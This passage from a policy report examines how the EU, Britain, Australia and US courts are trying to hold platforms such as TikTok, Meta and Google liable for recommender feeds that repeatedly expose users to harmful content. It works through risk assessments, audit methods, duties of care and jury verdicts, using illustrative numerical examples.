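The second of these would change the feed most. In the first section's invented example, a diet video scored 2.54 for user B, who rarely liked or shared such videos but kept watching them. Without viewing time, B's score would be 0.04, lower than user A's 0.14. The feed would no longer show people more of something only because they couldn't stop watching it. But a person with an eating disorder who likes and saves every diet video would still get many of them. TikTok might also switch to a close substitute, such as whether someone finished or replayed the video, so the Commission would have to define viewing time broadly.

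The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie notes that the press release does not specify how TikTok should test its algorithm, and suggests an independent audit with published results. The choice of test matters because TikTok reportedly designed its 2022 holdout to measure app use.

TikTok calls the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and says they distort the platform's architecture, in a statement quoted by Chan (2026) in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*. It also says it gives users "direct and intuitive control over their content experience". TikTok does not identify any particular error in the quoted statement.

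TikTok can now inspect the investigation file and reply in writing, and the Commission will consult the European Board for Digital Services before it decides. TikTok could be fined next year unless it resolves the issue, according to Reuters' *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026). It could offer binding commitments, as it did to close the advertising part of the case in December 2025. It could also challenge a final decision in the EU's courts.

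The Commission opened the case on 19 February 2024 and has yet to reach a final decision on the preliminary findings it issued in 2026. The February findings, described in the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), concern features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, and the July findings concern minors' accounts. The DSA allows interim measures when users face a risk of serious damage, and Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie points out that the Commission could use them now. A parallel inquiry into rabbit holes on Instagram, open since May 2024, has not produced even preliminary findings.

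### TikTok's own assessment of the risk

*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines how TikTok's 2025 risk report, which the DSA requires the company to publish, treats what TikTok calls "Concentrated Content". In the report, TikTok acknowledges that ranking by past engagement may narrow what people see, and that repeated viewing may harm their well-being even when every video complies with the rules. The company can therefore hardly argue that the harm was unforeseeable, and the dispute is about how seriously it examined the risk and how well it reduced it.

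TikTok did not rate this risk separately. It placed Concentrated Content in a broader category called "Online Engagement Risks", together with extended use, social comparison and dangerous challenges, among other things. The whole category received one set of ratings:

| | TikTok's rating |
|---|---|
| Severity | Medium-High |
| Probability | Likely |
| Risk before mitigation | Medium-High |
| Risk after mitigation | Medium |

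A single rating for several risks can improve while one of them stays the same. Suppose a company scores four risks from 1 to 5 and averages them. Its measures cut extended use from 4 to 3, dangerous challenges from 4 to 2 and social comparison from 3 to 2, but repeated exposure stays at 4. The average falls from 3.75 to 2.75, and a reader of the report would think the measures had reduced all four risks. TikTok may have combined its ratings differently. But as Isola notes, it gives little information about what the feed shows people after a first video on a theme, how often similar videos follow, or whether they become more extreme. Without this information, nobody can reconstruct how TikTok arrived at "Likely" for minors or for adults.

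TikTok also does not say in the report how much repetition its dispersion system allows, only that it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information". That description would fit a limit of three similar videos in a row or a limit of thirty. It would also fit a rule that separates similar videos without limiting their total number. Under such a rule, every third video could be about dieting, and a user who watched 540 videos a day would see 180 dieting videos.

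According to Isola, the biggest problem is in the evidence for the final rating. TikTok supports "Medium" partly with the number of videos it removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Dispersion works on videos that TikTok does not remove, so TikTok could double its removals without changing how often a teenager sees sad videos that comply with the rules. It could also fix dispersion without removing any more videos. The report also measures user tools by how many people adopt them, which doesn't show whether the tools changed anyone's feed.

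Comparing extreme exposure between users with dispersion and a holdout group without it would provide much better evidence. If TikTok has run such a comparison in Europe, it could include the results in its reply to the Commission.

### What the auditors checked

An independent auditor should have noticed that removals are the wrong evidence, but it is hard to establish whether any did. Solarova and colleagues studied the first DSA audits of TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, published in late 2024, but they looked at the rules on advertising, transparency and the profiling of minors, not at Articles 34 and 35. Those audits also came before TikTok's 2025 report, so the study shows how auditors work but not what they thought of Concentrated Content.

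The auditors used ISAE 3000, a general standard for assurance work that borrows its techniques from financial auditing. Under it, auditors inspect documents and samples of code, interview staff, watch procedures, get confirmation from third parties, and repeat some procedures themselves. These techniques suit a system such as a payment approval process, which works the same way until somebody changes it, but a recommender's output changes in response to what the user does. An auditor could confirm that TikTok has a dispersion model, that staff documented it, and that it was switched on during the visit, and still not know what happens to someone who watches diet videos for three weeks.

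The law does not force the auditor to go further, because it sets no specific threshold of evidence and requires only that the evidence be relevant, sufficient and reliable. Solarova and colleagues recommend adding tests with simulated users, and they warn that auditors may depend financially on the companies they audit. They also accept that very detailed standards could become too rigid for platforms that differ and keep changing. This concern about method is fair, but it does not justify accepting removal figures as evidence about videos that stay up.

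### Is "effective" a result or an effort?

If effective mitigation is a process duty, TikTok complies by choosing sensible measures, testing them and correcting them when they fail, whereas an outcome duty would require the measures to keep the risk down.

There is a good case for the process reading. The DSA calls this group of obligations due diligence, and under its preamble, platforms should use the necessary means and mitigate diligently. Article 35 lists types of measures a platform may adopt, such as testing and adapting its recommender, but sets no limit that the platform must meet. The words "reasonable" and "proportionate" also concern the company's choices. On this reading, "effective" means suited to the risk, judged by what the company knew at the time, just as a doctor who treats a patient competently has done their duty even if the patient does not recover. It would also be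 unfair to fine a company billions for missing a target that nobody had set.

The outcome reading starts from the word "effective", which would add almost nothing to "reasonable" if a measure counted as effective because a careful company had chosen it. The same preamble expects measures to be effective against the specific risks identified. Isola argues that effectiveness here should be judged by outcomes, meaning how often and for how long users receive successive recommendations that are harmful because of their repetition. The Commission's objections also concern outcomes, since it complains that the feed still recommends similar videos too often, not that TikTok chose dispersion carelessly.

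Isola uses "outcome" for what this report calls exposure, which makes the outcome reading much more workable. TikTok controls and records how many sad videos its software recommends to a 15-year-old, though it cannot control whether that teenager becomes depressed. A duty to limit a measured risk is still an outcome duty, and a regulator can check it without anyone's health records. However, the link from exposure to illness then depends on expert judgement. If the experts are wrong about which videos do harm, TikTok could meet the duty without making anyone healthier.

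The Commission complains that dispersion does not "sufficiently" reduce repetition, but the published findings give no standard for what would be sufficient. Suppose dispersion cuts the share of sad videos in heavy viewers' feeds from 60% to 45%. At 200 videos a day, they would see 90 sad videos instead of 120. A court could call dispersion effective because it reduced the number, but a psychiatrist might consider 90 a day nearly as harmful as 120.

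The most defensible reading is probably a mixture, in which a platform has to show that its measures substantially reduce the exposure they target but does not have to guarantee a safe level for everyone. The company, which has the data, would then be responsible for measuring the reduction. This reading also fits the requirement that the measures be reasonable and proportionate, since a company that had reduced exposure as far as it reasonably could would not be liable for the rest.

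TikTok could lose on either reading, because its published report contains no evidence that dispersion reduces repetition. The charge under Article 34 is even easier to prove, because the Commission can show from the documents alone that TikTok's assessment was poor. But if only that charge survived in court, TikTok might be able to comply without changing the feed, by rating Concentrated Content separately and explaining its reasoning better.

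Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, blames the law for this difficulty. The DSA starts from the platforms' own reports and leaves regulators to prove non-compliance without first setting clear standards. Dittmer wants binding design standards and a requirement that companies prove, with specific evidence, that they meet them. The changes the Commission now wants are partly of this kind. One of them, switching off viewing time, is a design requirement, but TikTok could comply fully and still show a user a feed full of diet videos. Only the regular tests the Commission also wants would reveal whether that had happened.

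### Secret tests and lawful videos

Officials told reporters that they had spent two and a half years building some of the world's most advanced investigative tools, and that the methods had to stay secret so that platforms could not game them. The concern is realistic, since Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise the official emissions test, whose procedure was public, and to run cleanly only during it. A platform that knew which accounts belonged to the Commission, or exactly how they behaved, could similarly change what it showed those accounts.

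But a company cannot properly contest a test it knows nothing about. Amnesty published the rules of behaviour used in its test, so TikTok could argue that the design had predetermined the result. Outsiders could then judge that argument, and they found it partly right. Nobody can do this for the Commission's tests, and the question about the "not interested" button, for example, remains unresolved. Other platforms also can't learn from the case how much repetition is too much.

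TikTok's right to inspect the file answers this objection only if the file includes the methods. EU law lets the Commission withhold confidential information and its own internal documents, and it has not said publicly whether the test protocols fall into either category. The Commission could keep the identities of its accounts and the timing of future tests secret while giving TikTok the number of accounts, the rules they followed, the definitions of the themes and the labelled videos. It would then have to use different rules next time, at some expense, but that is justified when the fine might run to billions. A court could also appoint an expert to repeat the tests with new accounts.

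The other objection is about free expression, because a regulator is asking a company to show some people fewer legal videos. Amnesty's reviewers found that many of these videos come from users talking about their own depression. Officials reply that the case is not about removing content, since the videos would stay online and anyone could search for them. But a steep drop in recommendations may feel much like removal to a creator who gets almost all their views from the feed.

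How many viewers a creator loses when the feed limits recommendations depends on who watches. Suppose the feed stops recommending diet videos to people who have seen 20 that week, and a video would otherwise have reached 10,000 people. If 5% of them have reached that limit, the creator loses 500 viewers. A creator whose viewers are mainly people with eating disorders might lose 6,000, some of whom may depend on the videos for support.

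The Commission's main demand, that TikTok ignore viewing time, is easier to defend on freedom of expression grounds than a limit on particular themes. It would treat cooking, politics and sadness alike, so no official would have to decide which lawful subjects people should see less of. But it is less precise, because it would change the feeds of millions of healthy users who were happy with them. A limit on sad videos would leave most people's feeds unchanged, but someone would have to define sadness. Article 35 requires TikTok to weigh these effects on expression, and a court would probably expect the Commission to have done the same before ordering a particular design.

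### The KIDS Act proposal

The Commission is also trying to write part of its case into law. On 17 September 2026 it proposed the EU KIDS Act ("Keeping Internet Digital Spaces Accountable and Trustworthy"). The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* presents the law as a way to harmonise diverging national rules. Most press coverage was about the age limits. Smalley (2026) reports in *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law* that children could open their own social media accounts only from age 15. Those aged 13 and 14 could have "mini accounts" under a parent's control, with an hour of use a day.

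The age limits are only a small part of the draft EU KIDS Act, which has more than 40 articles, according to Dreyer's *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*. Much of the draft concerns design, partly for constitutional reasons. EU countries have traditionally kept control over protecting minors from individual films or programmes, as a matter of cultural policy. The existing duty to protect minors under Article 28 of the DSA is very vague, and the Commission's guidelines on it are not binding. *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) explains that the new act would turn some of these guidelines into firm rules. Article 9 of the act, for example, would bar platforms from using designs "intended or likely to encourage" compulsive or excessive use by minors, such as endless feeds without meaningful breaks.

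For recommenders, officials told Martin and other reporters that the act would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children, and that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this rule. Rijo (2026), in *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts*, describes a stricter rule, under which recommenders would have to drop implicit engagement signals for minors altogether. The difference is large. Write a simplified score as

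S = 0.99 × engagement + 0.01 × stated preference

This ranking does not rely solely on engagement, so it would satisfy the weaker rule, but the feed would be almost the same as before. TikTok could argue that it already complies because it uses "not interested" taps. Under the stricter version, TikTok would have to give viewing time no weight. It might still be able to use likes, since companies such as Meta class them as explicit signals.

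In either form, a regulator could check this design rule by inspecting the ranking formula, without test accounts or psychiatrists. The rule would not cover how many diet videos a 16-year-old sees. Rijo reports that large platforms would also have to file audited compliance plans within 30 days. These audits could have the same weakness as those under Article 37 if auditors only read documents. The existing DSA authorities would enforce the rules for social media.

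The design rules would apply to every user unless the platform had established that the user was over 18. Adults who wanted the ordinary feed would therefore have to prove their age. On behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Schmon (2026) objects in *EU Kids Act Won't Keep the Internet Accountable and Trustworthy* that the act would put services behind age gates and undermine all users' privacy. A platform could avoid some of these problems by giving everyone the children's ranking, but it would have little commercial reason to do so.

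Adults who prove their age would lose the protection, including those with eating disorders or depression, whom the Commission names alongside minors in its findings. A second proposal, the Digital Fairness Act, covers consumers of all ages. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that these two proposals are the first EU legislative texts with "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Before the Digital Fairness Act proposal was published, Isola expected it to require controls for switching off features such as autoplay, which would help people who want to use those controls. Until the European Parliament and the member states agree to the KIDS Act, the Commission has only the DSA to use against TikTok's feed.

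## Statutory duties of care in Britain and Australia

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 and the digital duty of care that Australia's parliament passed in November 2026 both require companies to protect children from harmful feeds. In Britain, a company can meet its duty by carrying out a published list of measures, so the dispute over whether "effective" refers to a result or an effort matters much less there than under the DSA. Australia's duty is broader and has no such list.

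### What British children must be kept from

Under the Online Safety Act, services that children are likely to use must assess the risks to children of different ages, including risks from their algorithms. They must then take proportionate measures against those risks. The level of protection depends on the class of content:

- Primary priority content is pornography and anything that encourages, promotes or gives instructions for suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Services must use proportionate systems designed to prevent children of any age from encountering it.
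- Priority content includes bullying, serious violence and dangerous stunts. Services must protect children in the age groups at risk.
- Non-designated content is any other kind that presents a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children. Ofcom, the regulator, has put content that promotes depression or hopelessness in this class, along with content that shames people for their bodies.

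These classes sort content by what it promotes, and the main viewer characteristic that matters is age. A company therefore doesn't need to know which users are ill, but much context-dependent harm falls outside the strictest class. In Amnesty's 2023 sample, few of the videos in which people described their own distress would count as encouraging or promoting anything, even if a depressed 14-year-old saw hundreds of them.

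### Ofcom's measures for feeds

Ofcom turns the duties into codes of practice. It has called recommender systems "children's main pathway to harm online" (Ofcom, 2024), and its draft code had three main measures for them, as About Manchester's *Tech firms told to tame toxic algorithms to protect children online* reported. Riskier services with a recommender would have to:

1. use highly effective age checks to find out which users are children;
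2. filter the most harmful content out of those children's feeds and make other harmful content less visible and prominent;
3. let children give the feed negative feedback, so that it learns what they don't want to see.

Ofcom tightened these measures in the final version, which it published in April 2025. *Online platforms can expect focus on algorithms under UK child safety codes* (Figueiredo, 2025) reports that a senior official called the new approach "precautionary" because companies must do more than hold back content already flagged as harmful. For instance, if software estimates a 40% chance that a video promotes an eating disorder, a cautious company would keep it out of children's feeds until someone had checked it.

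Making content less prominent is a looser requirement than filtering it out. In the first section's invented example, a diet video scored 2.54 for user B and a cooking clip scored 1.2. If a company halved the diet video's score to 1.27, the video would still rank first. A reduction that works for most children could leave the ranking unchanged for those who watch such videos most.

### When following the code counts as compliance

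The Act treats a company as complying with a safety duty if it uses the measures that the code recommends for that duty. A company may use other measures, but it must record them and may have to defend them. The Act also requires the code's measures to be clear and detailed enough for companies to know what they involve in practice. "Keep videos likely to promote eating disorders out of children's feeds" could meet this requirement, but "protect girls with eating disorders" would be too vague.

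Suppose that, without a filter, 10 of the 500 videos a girl watches each week would promote eating disorders. A filter that catches 90% of such videos leaves her with one a week. A slightly more expensive filter catches 98% and leaves her with one every five weeks. Unless the code sets a standard of accuracy, a company with the first filter has done what the code recommends and has no legal reason to buy the second.

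The main argument for the rule is that a company can find out what it has to do before it is fined, and a small forum doesn't have to guess what a court will think of its design. Ofcom can also match the requirements to the service. Its *Codes at a glance* applies a yearly review by the most senior governance body only to large services, and its *Draft amendments to the Protection of Children Code of Practice* bases the need for a crisis-response plan on size and risk.

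Free expression is another reason. A company that faces heavy fines for failing to "protect" children is likely to hide anything doubtful, including videos about recovery, and a specific list limits how much it needs to hide. The list has not ended the complaints, though. Critics of the Act still object to built-in over-removal of users' content, according to the internet law blogger Graham Smith (2026), in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*

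In 5Rights Foundation's *Enforcing the Online Safety Act for Children* (2024), published before the first code existed, a coalition of children's groups warned Ofcom that codifying what the industry already did would not be enough. It rejected "tick-box" solutions and asked for measurable outcomes. Measures based on existing practice make weaker companies catch up but don't require leading ones to improve. Critics, including campaigners from bereaved families, call the arrangement a "safe harbour" because a company that follows the code keeps its protection even if its own data show that children are still being hurt.

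A company can still do more than the code recommends without losing that protection, so the rule removes only the legal pressure to do more. The lack of pressure matters most when the company knows something Ofcom doesn't, such as the result of a holdout test. Ofcom can add a measure, but it has to consult first and then submit the change to the government. The rule also doesn't cover the duty to assess risks, so a company that had followed every measure could still be in breach if its risk assessment left out what its own research had found about teenage girls.

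### Exposure after the first nine months

The duties to protect children took effect in July 2025. Ofcom can demand internal documents, require a company to run a test of its algorithm while officials watch remotely, and appoint an outside expert to report on a service. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

In its best-known penalties of 2025 under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom fined the forum 4chan £20,000 for not answering information requests and a pornography company £1 million for inadequate age checks. The Wikimedia Foundation lost that year's most prominent British court challenge, over which services could face the Act's heaviest duties. The penalties did not concern ranking, and none of these cases tested what a feed may show a child.

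The results for children have been disappointing so far. At a hearing of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 3 November, the chair cited an Ofcom report that found "no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content" nine months after the duties began, and asked the witnesses whether the Online Safety Act could still achieve its aims (*The Online Safety Act*, 2026, uncorrected transcript).

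It isn't clear from that finding alone whether companies ignored the code, in which case Ofcom needs to enforce it, or followed it to little effect, in which case Ofcom needs to rewrite it. If exposure was measured as the share of children who saw anything harmful in a given month, the figure would stay the same even if the worst-affected children went from 100 harmful videos a week to 10. There is also no way to tell, unless there is a comparison group, whether exposure would have risen without the code.

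Smith reports that the Act's supporters call its enforcement a paper tiger. Ofcom replied in written evidence to the Lords committee that its legal duties limit its pace, because it must consult, rely on robust evidence, respect human rights law and let companies respond. Smith thinks this fairly describes what this kind of regulation involves, and that a scheme with dozens of statutory documents was always going to take years.

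The government is preparing to ban under-16s from social media. Smith quotes a minister as saying the ban would cover platforms where people interact and post material, "alongside having an algorithm". Ofcom could then check whether a 15-year-old had an account without needing to know what the feed had shown them. The ban would not protect 16- and 17-year-olds.

### Australia's broader duty

In *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia*, the Australian Government first proposed that companies should take "reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable online harms". It published a draft law on 8 September 2026 and took comments for two weeks. Parliament gave the bill final approval on 25 November, by 97 votes to 43 in the lower house, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026). The opposition has promised to repeal the law if it wins the 2028 election.

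Under the Australian Government's draft *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), a company "must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, a safe online environment". Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) quotes a later wording, under which services must "take appropriate action to ensure" such an environment. The draft wording is closer to a duty to achieve a result, because a company has to provide a safe environment unless it can't reasonably do so. The later wording puts more weight on effort, and courts will have to decide how much the change matters. The draft delays the duty until a year after Royal Assent, so if the final Act keeps that timetable, the duty will apply from late 2027 at the earliest.

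The draft defines what is reasonably practicable by listing what to weigh:

- how likely the harm is and how bad it might be;
- what the company knows, or ought reasonably to know, about the risk and the ways to reduce it;
- whether suitable ways to reduce it exist;
- whether their cost, or their effect on privacy, is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

The "ought reasonably to know" test gives companies less reason to avoid measuring harm. A platform that could easily have checked how many diet videos its heaviest viewers receive can't defend itself by saying it never looked.

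The draft treats recommenders, endless feeds and some other features as having "negative behavioural impacts", and requires social media companies to keep them from operating for children under 16. The regulator doesn't have to show that a particular feed was harmful. The definition of a recommender covers any selection based on information linked to a user's account, so even a chronological feed of the accounts someone follows would probably count. But the definition may not cover a feed based on data from the device when a 15-year-old scrolls without logging in. The rule on endless feeds would have to cover that case.

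The draft law protects adults less than children. It lists material that promotes disordered eating as harmful to children, but not as "seriously harmful" material from which everyone must be protected. A 25-year-old with anorexia would therefore depend on the tools that let users control their feeds. *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026) reports that the final law requires these tools to include a way to turn the algorithm off.

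### Who checks, and what a breach costs

Under the draft, companies would mostly assess themselves. They would have to write an assessment at least once a year, and before any change that could add new risks, recording how effective they expect each measure to be and why. TikTok's EU report, which used removals as evidence about videos that stay up, would look weak against that requirement. The regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, could demand the assessment within 30 days and set benchmarks for it. Biometric Update's *Australia builds enforcement layer behind age assurance laws* reported that the government's earlier plans listed audit powers among the enforcement tools, but the draft does not seem to require a yearly independent audit as the DSA does.

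The Australian draft lets the commissioner and approved researchers use "sock puppet identities", meaning test accounts, regardless of a platform's terms of service, and nobody can sue them over work done in good faith. EU law doesn't clearly provide this. Approved researchers must work for an Australian university, so Amnesty could not use this permission for its own tests. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) shows that the bill introduced in parliament also had provisions on test accounts and on researchers' access to data.

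The government proposed a maximum penalty of A$109 million. The Greens, whose votes it needed in the Senate, had the maximum raised to 5% of global revenue, which is more than A$109 million for any company with revenue above about A$2.2 billion. They also secured a right for users to sue.

The US ambassador, David Brat, said that "vaguely defined 'harms'" and penalties of this size would push platforms to censor lawful speech. The Queensland Council for Civil Liberties' *Digital Duty of Care* makes the same objection. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose recommending recovery videos to teenagers earns a company $10 million a year but raises its yearly risk of a $5 billion fine by half a percentage point. The expected cost is $25 million a year, so the company will stop recommending them. British companies can reduce this risk by following the code. Australian companies will have guidelines,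 but under the draft, following them doesn't necessarily count as compliance.

### Proving a case about one feed

Suppose a feed shows large numbers of diet videos to 16-year-old girls with eating disorders, and the regulator takes the company to court.

| Law and situation | What the regulator would have to show |
|---|---|
| Britain, the company relies on the code | It failed to carry out a recommended measure |
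| Britain, the company chose its own measures | They were not proportionate systems designed to keep the content from children |
| Australia (September draft) | The girls were not protected from harmful material or from harm linked to the feed's design, and the company could reasonably have protected them |
| Australia (September draft), if the girls were 15 and the feed was on social media | The recommender was running for them, and the company could reasonably have prevented it |

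In Britain, Ofcom could use labelled videos and exposure logs to show, without anyone's diagnosis, that the company kept recommending videos it had reason to think promoted eating disorders. But a few such videos in a test account's feed would prove little, because the duty is to run a system designed to prevent exposure, and any filter makes mistakes. If the diet videos were too mild to count as promoting an illness, Ofcom might be able to challenge only the risk assessment, not the feed.

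An Australian court could consider the girls' illness, because the severity of the harm is part of the legal test. Internal research like Meta's study of body dissatisfaction would be good evidence that a company knew of the risk. The regulator would also need to prove that a better design was available at a tolerable cost, and a holdout like TikTok's could supply much of that proof. If the holdout showed that a limit on repetition cut daily use by 1%, the company would struggle to argue that the cost was grossly disproportionate to a risk of self-harm.

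Australians who sue on their own behalf will have a harder task. Tina Popa, a law lecturer quoted by So, says the new right offers people compensation when a platform's design and operation cause them harm. Each claimant would therefore have to prove that the feed harmed them personally.

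## American verdicts and settlements over feed design

American juries have already heard personal claims over feed design. The plaintiffs rely on negligence, a part of ordinary injury law that applies to feeds without any special statute.

### Negligence applied to a feed

A plaintiff has to prove four things:

- Duty: the company had to take care not to harm people like her, mainly because it could foresee the harm.
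- Breach: it took less care than a reasonable company would have taken.
- Causation: this lack of care contributed to her injury.
- Damage: she suffered an injury that the law compensates, such as depression.

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a way to think about breach that law students still learn. In its modern form, leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P is how much it lowers the probability of an injury, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a pause after every 50 videos would cost a platform $5 a year per teenage user in lost advertising, and the injury would be a $3 million loss. If the pause lowers each teenager's yearly risk by 1 in 100,000, it prevents an expected loss of $30 per teenager per year, and the platform should have it. But if it lowers the risk by only 1 in a million, it prevents an expected loss of $3,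 and the platform can leave it out.

Jurors don't normally do this calculation, but it shows that breach, like causation, can depend on a measured effect. At the invented self-harm rate used earlier for TikTok's holdout, a test on 15 million people could detect the larger reduction of about 150 cases a year, but not the smaller one of 15.

Negligence combines features of an outcome duty and a process duty, because a company pays only if someone was hurt and the company failed to take reasonable care.

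### Section 230 and the line between design and content

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, protects online services from liability for information that someone else provided. Someone defamed in a Facebook post can sue the person who wrote it but generally not Facebook. Users make nearly everything a feed shows, so a company sued over its feed will argue that users' posts caused the harm.

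Plaintiffs answer that they are suing over the product. Several courts have accepted this argument for features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, which keeps loading posts. The highest court of Massachusetts did so in April 2026 because the state alleged harm from Instagram's design, not from what users had published, according to Law360's *Massachusetts High Court Rejects Section 230 Defense In Instagram Addiction Suit* (2026). Judge Carolyn Kuhl took a similar view in the Los Angeles Superior Court's *P.F., et al. v. Meta Platforms, Inc., et al* (2025), writing that a company can be liable for harm from infinite scroll even if the feature led the user to content that was also harmful.

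Critics think a feed's design can't be separated from its content in this way. Platformer's *Can you have child safety and Section 230, too?* quotes a thought experiment by the writer Mike Masnick, who imagines an Instagram with the same scroll, autoplay and recommendations in which every post is a video of paint drying. He means that a feed holds people's attention only if its content does. Platformer itself argues that endless scrolling, like a slot machine, encourages overuse whatever the feed contains. Invented figures for a teenager's daily use illustrate how far each side is right.

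| | Ordinary videos | Only paint drying |
|---|---|---|
| Endless feed | 4 hours | 5 minutes |
| Feed that stops every 50 videos | 2 hours | 5 minutes |

Endless scrolling adds two hours in the first column and nothing in the second. So the design needs interesting content to have an effect, as Masnick argues, but with ordinary videos it doubles the teenager's use. A platform can measure that increase in an A/B test without labelling any videos.

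Ranking is harder to classify than scrolling because its purpose is to choose other people's content. The federal judge in charge of thousands of similar lawsuits found that Section 230 placed "a fairly significant limitation" on claims by states and school districts, and barred some claims over features that concerned Meta's role as a publisher. Meta and TikTok tried to appeal immediately against the claims she allowed. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit appeals court dismissed their appeals in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), holding that Section 230 is a defence to liability and does not give companies immunity from being sued. In the western states it covers, companies will therefore usually have to go through a trial before they can appeal on this ground, and by then plaintiffs will have seen many of their internal documents.

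*Anderson v. TikTok, Inc* (Shwartz, 2024), from the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, is the ruling that goes furthest on recommendations. Nylah Anderson, aged ten, died after copying a dangerous "challenge" in a video that TikTok had recommended on her For You page. Her mother sued, and a trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230. The appeals court revived most of it. The Supreme Court had said in another case that a platform's selection and arrangement of posts can be its own speech under the First Amendment. The appeals court concluded that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech under Section 230 too, so the law did not protect them. The court took the mother's allegations as true, as courts do at this stage, so the ruling doesn't establish that TikTok was negligent.

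The *Anderson* ruling has limits that matter for context-dependent harm. The court stressed that TikTok had promoted the video without any specific input from the girl, and said the result might be different if she had searched for it. It also noted that the Supreme Court had left open the case of algorithms that "respond solely to how users act online". TikTok accepted that its algorithm, as the complaint described it, was not of that kind. But if user B gets diet videos purely because B keeps watching them, the company could argue that the feed contains no message of its own and falls outside *Anderson*. By this logic, a platform that adds its own rules about what people should see, including safety rules, may perversely find it harder to claim protection than one that only follows watch time.

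The law professor Eric Goldman objected to the ruling in *Bonkers Opinion Repeals Section 230 In the Third Circuit*, writing that holding the wrong party liable does not serve justice. The privacy group EPIC agreed with the outcome but not the reasoning. In *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning*, EPIC asks whether the harm came from other people's material or from the company's own conduct, such as repeatedly showing dangerous videos to a child. This test fits accumulated exposure better because it treats repetition as something the company did, whatever signals it used. But other courts don't have to follow *Anderson*, and a New York judge relied on Section 230 to dismiss the suit by Chase Nasca's parents.

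### The Los Angeles verdict

A woman known in court as K.G.M. brought the first of these cases to reach a jury. She started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and told the jury she had been on social media "all day long" as a child, according to PBS News' *Instagram and YouTube found liable in landmark social media addiction trial*. She was 20 at the time of the verdict. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, which left Meta and Google as the defendants.

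Her lawyers focused on the products' design and said little about particular posts, as Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed* explains. They blamed features including infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendation systems that kept selecting material to hold her attention, according to the R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech*. An account of the case by the law firm Hollingsworth LLP also lists push notifications.

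Lawyers distinguish between general causation, which is whether something can cause a kind of injury at all, and specific causation, which is whether it did so in a particular person. On the general question, K.G.M. relied on an expert witness, Bagot, who concluded that features such as autoplay could cause the kinds of mental harm K.G.M. described. Law360's *Social Media Giants Must Face Expert Testimony On Harm* (2025) reported that Kuhl let most of the plaintiffs' experts testify provided they focused on design. On the specific question, K.G.M. testified that infinite scroll had harmed her, that autoplay had contributed to her addiction, and that social media had contributed to her anxiety and depression.

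Like the people Instagram surveyed, the plaintiff can't know how she would have felt with a different design, but a jury can hear from the people around her and compare her account with theirs.

The jury had to decide whether Meta's negligence was "a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M.", according to the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026). In California, a substantial factor is one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. This resembles the "more than minimal" contribution that the coroner found in Molly Russell's case. Meta argued that K.G.M.'s turbulent home life explained her problems, and a spokesperson said after the verdict that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app", as the Daily Herald reported. But if her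 home life accounted for most of her depression and Instagram for a fifth, the jury could still find that Meta's negligence was a substantial factor.

The jury also had to decide whether Meta knew, or should reasonably have known, that Instagram was likely to be dangerous to minors, and whether it had failed to warn them. It answered yes to all seven questions on the form. The form for YouTube had matching questions about Google. The jury reached its verdict on 25 March 2026, the ninth day of deliberations, and split 10–2 on negligence, according to the Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million*. California requires nine of twelve jurors to agree in a civil case. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and, because it found that the companies had acted with malice, another $3 million in punitive damages. Meta has to pay 70% of the total and Google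 30%.

Both companies asked Kuhl to set the verdict aside, and she refused on 9 June. Meta had argued that K.G.M.'s addiction came from what other people posted, such as messages, likes and photos. Kuhl answered that there was substantial evidence of harm from Meta's design features "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared", according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*. She also said that Section 230 does not address the companies' design choices, Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026) reported. Meta appealed in July, according to the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), and Google has said it will appeal too.

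Kuhl's reasoning protects the verdict from Section 230, but it also limits what the verdict establishes about ranking. The jurors had to disregard the content of the posts. They could decide whether an endless feed had harmed K.G.M. by keeping her there for hours, but not whether hundreds of videos about one subject had harmed her. Chase Nasca's parents are concerned mainly with the content. An auditor's complete log of the themes in K.G.M.'s feed would have been largely irrelevant to her claim.

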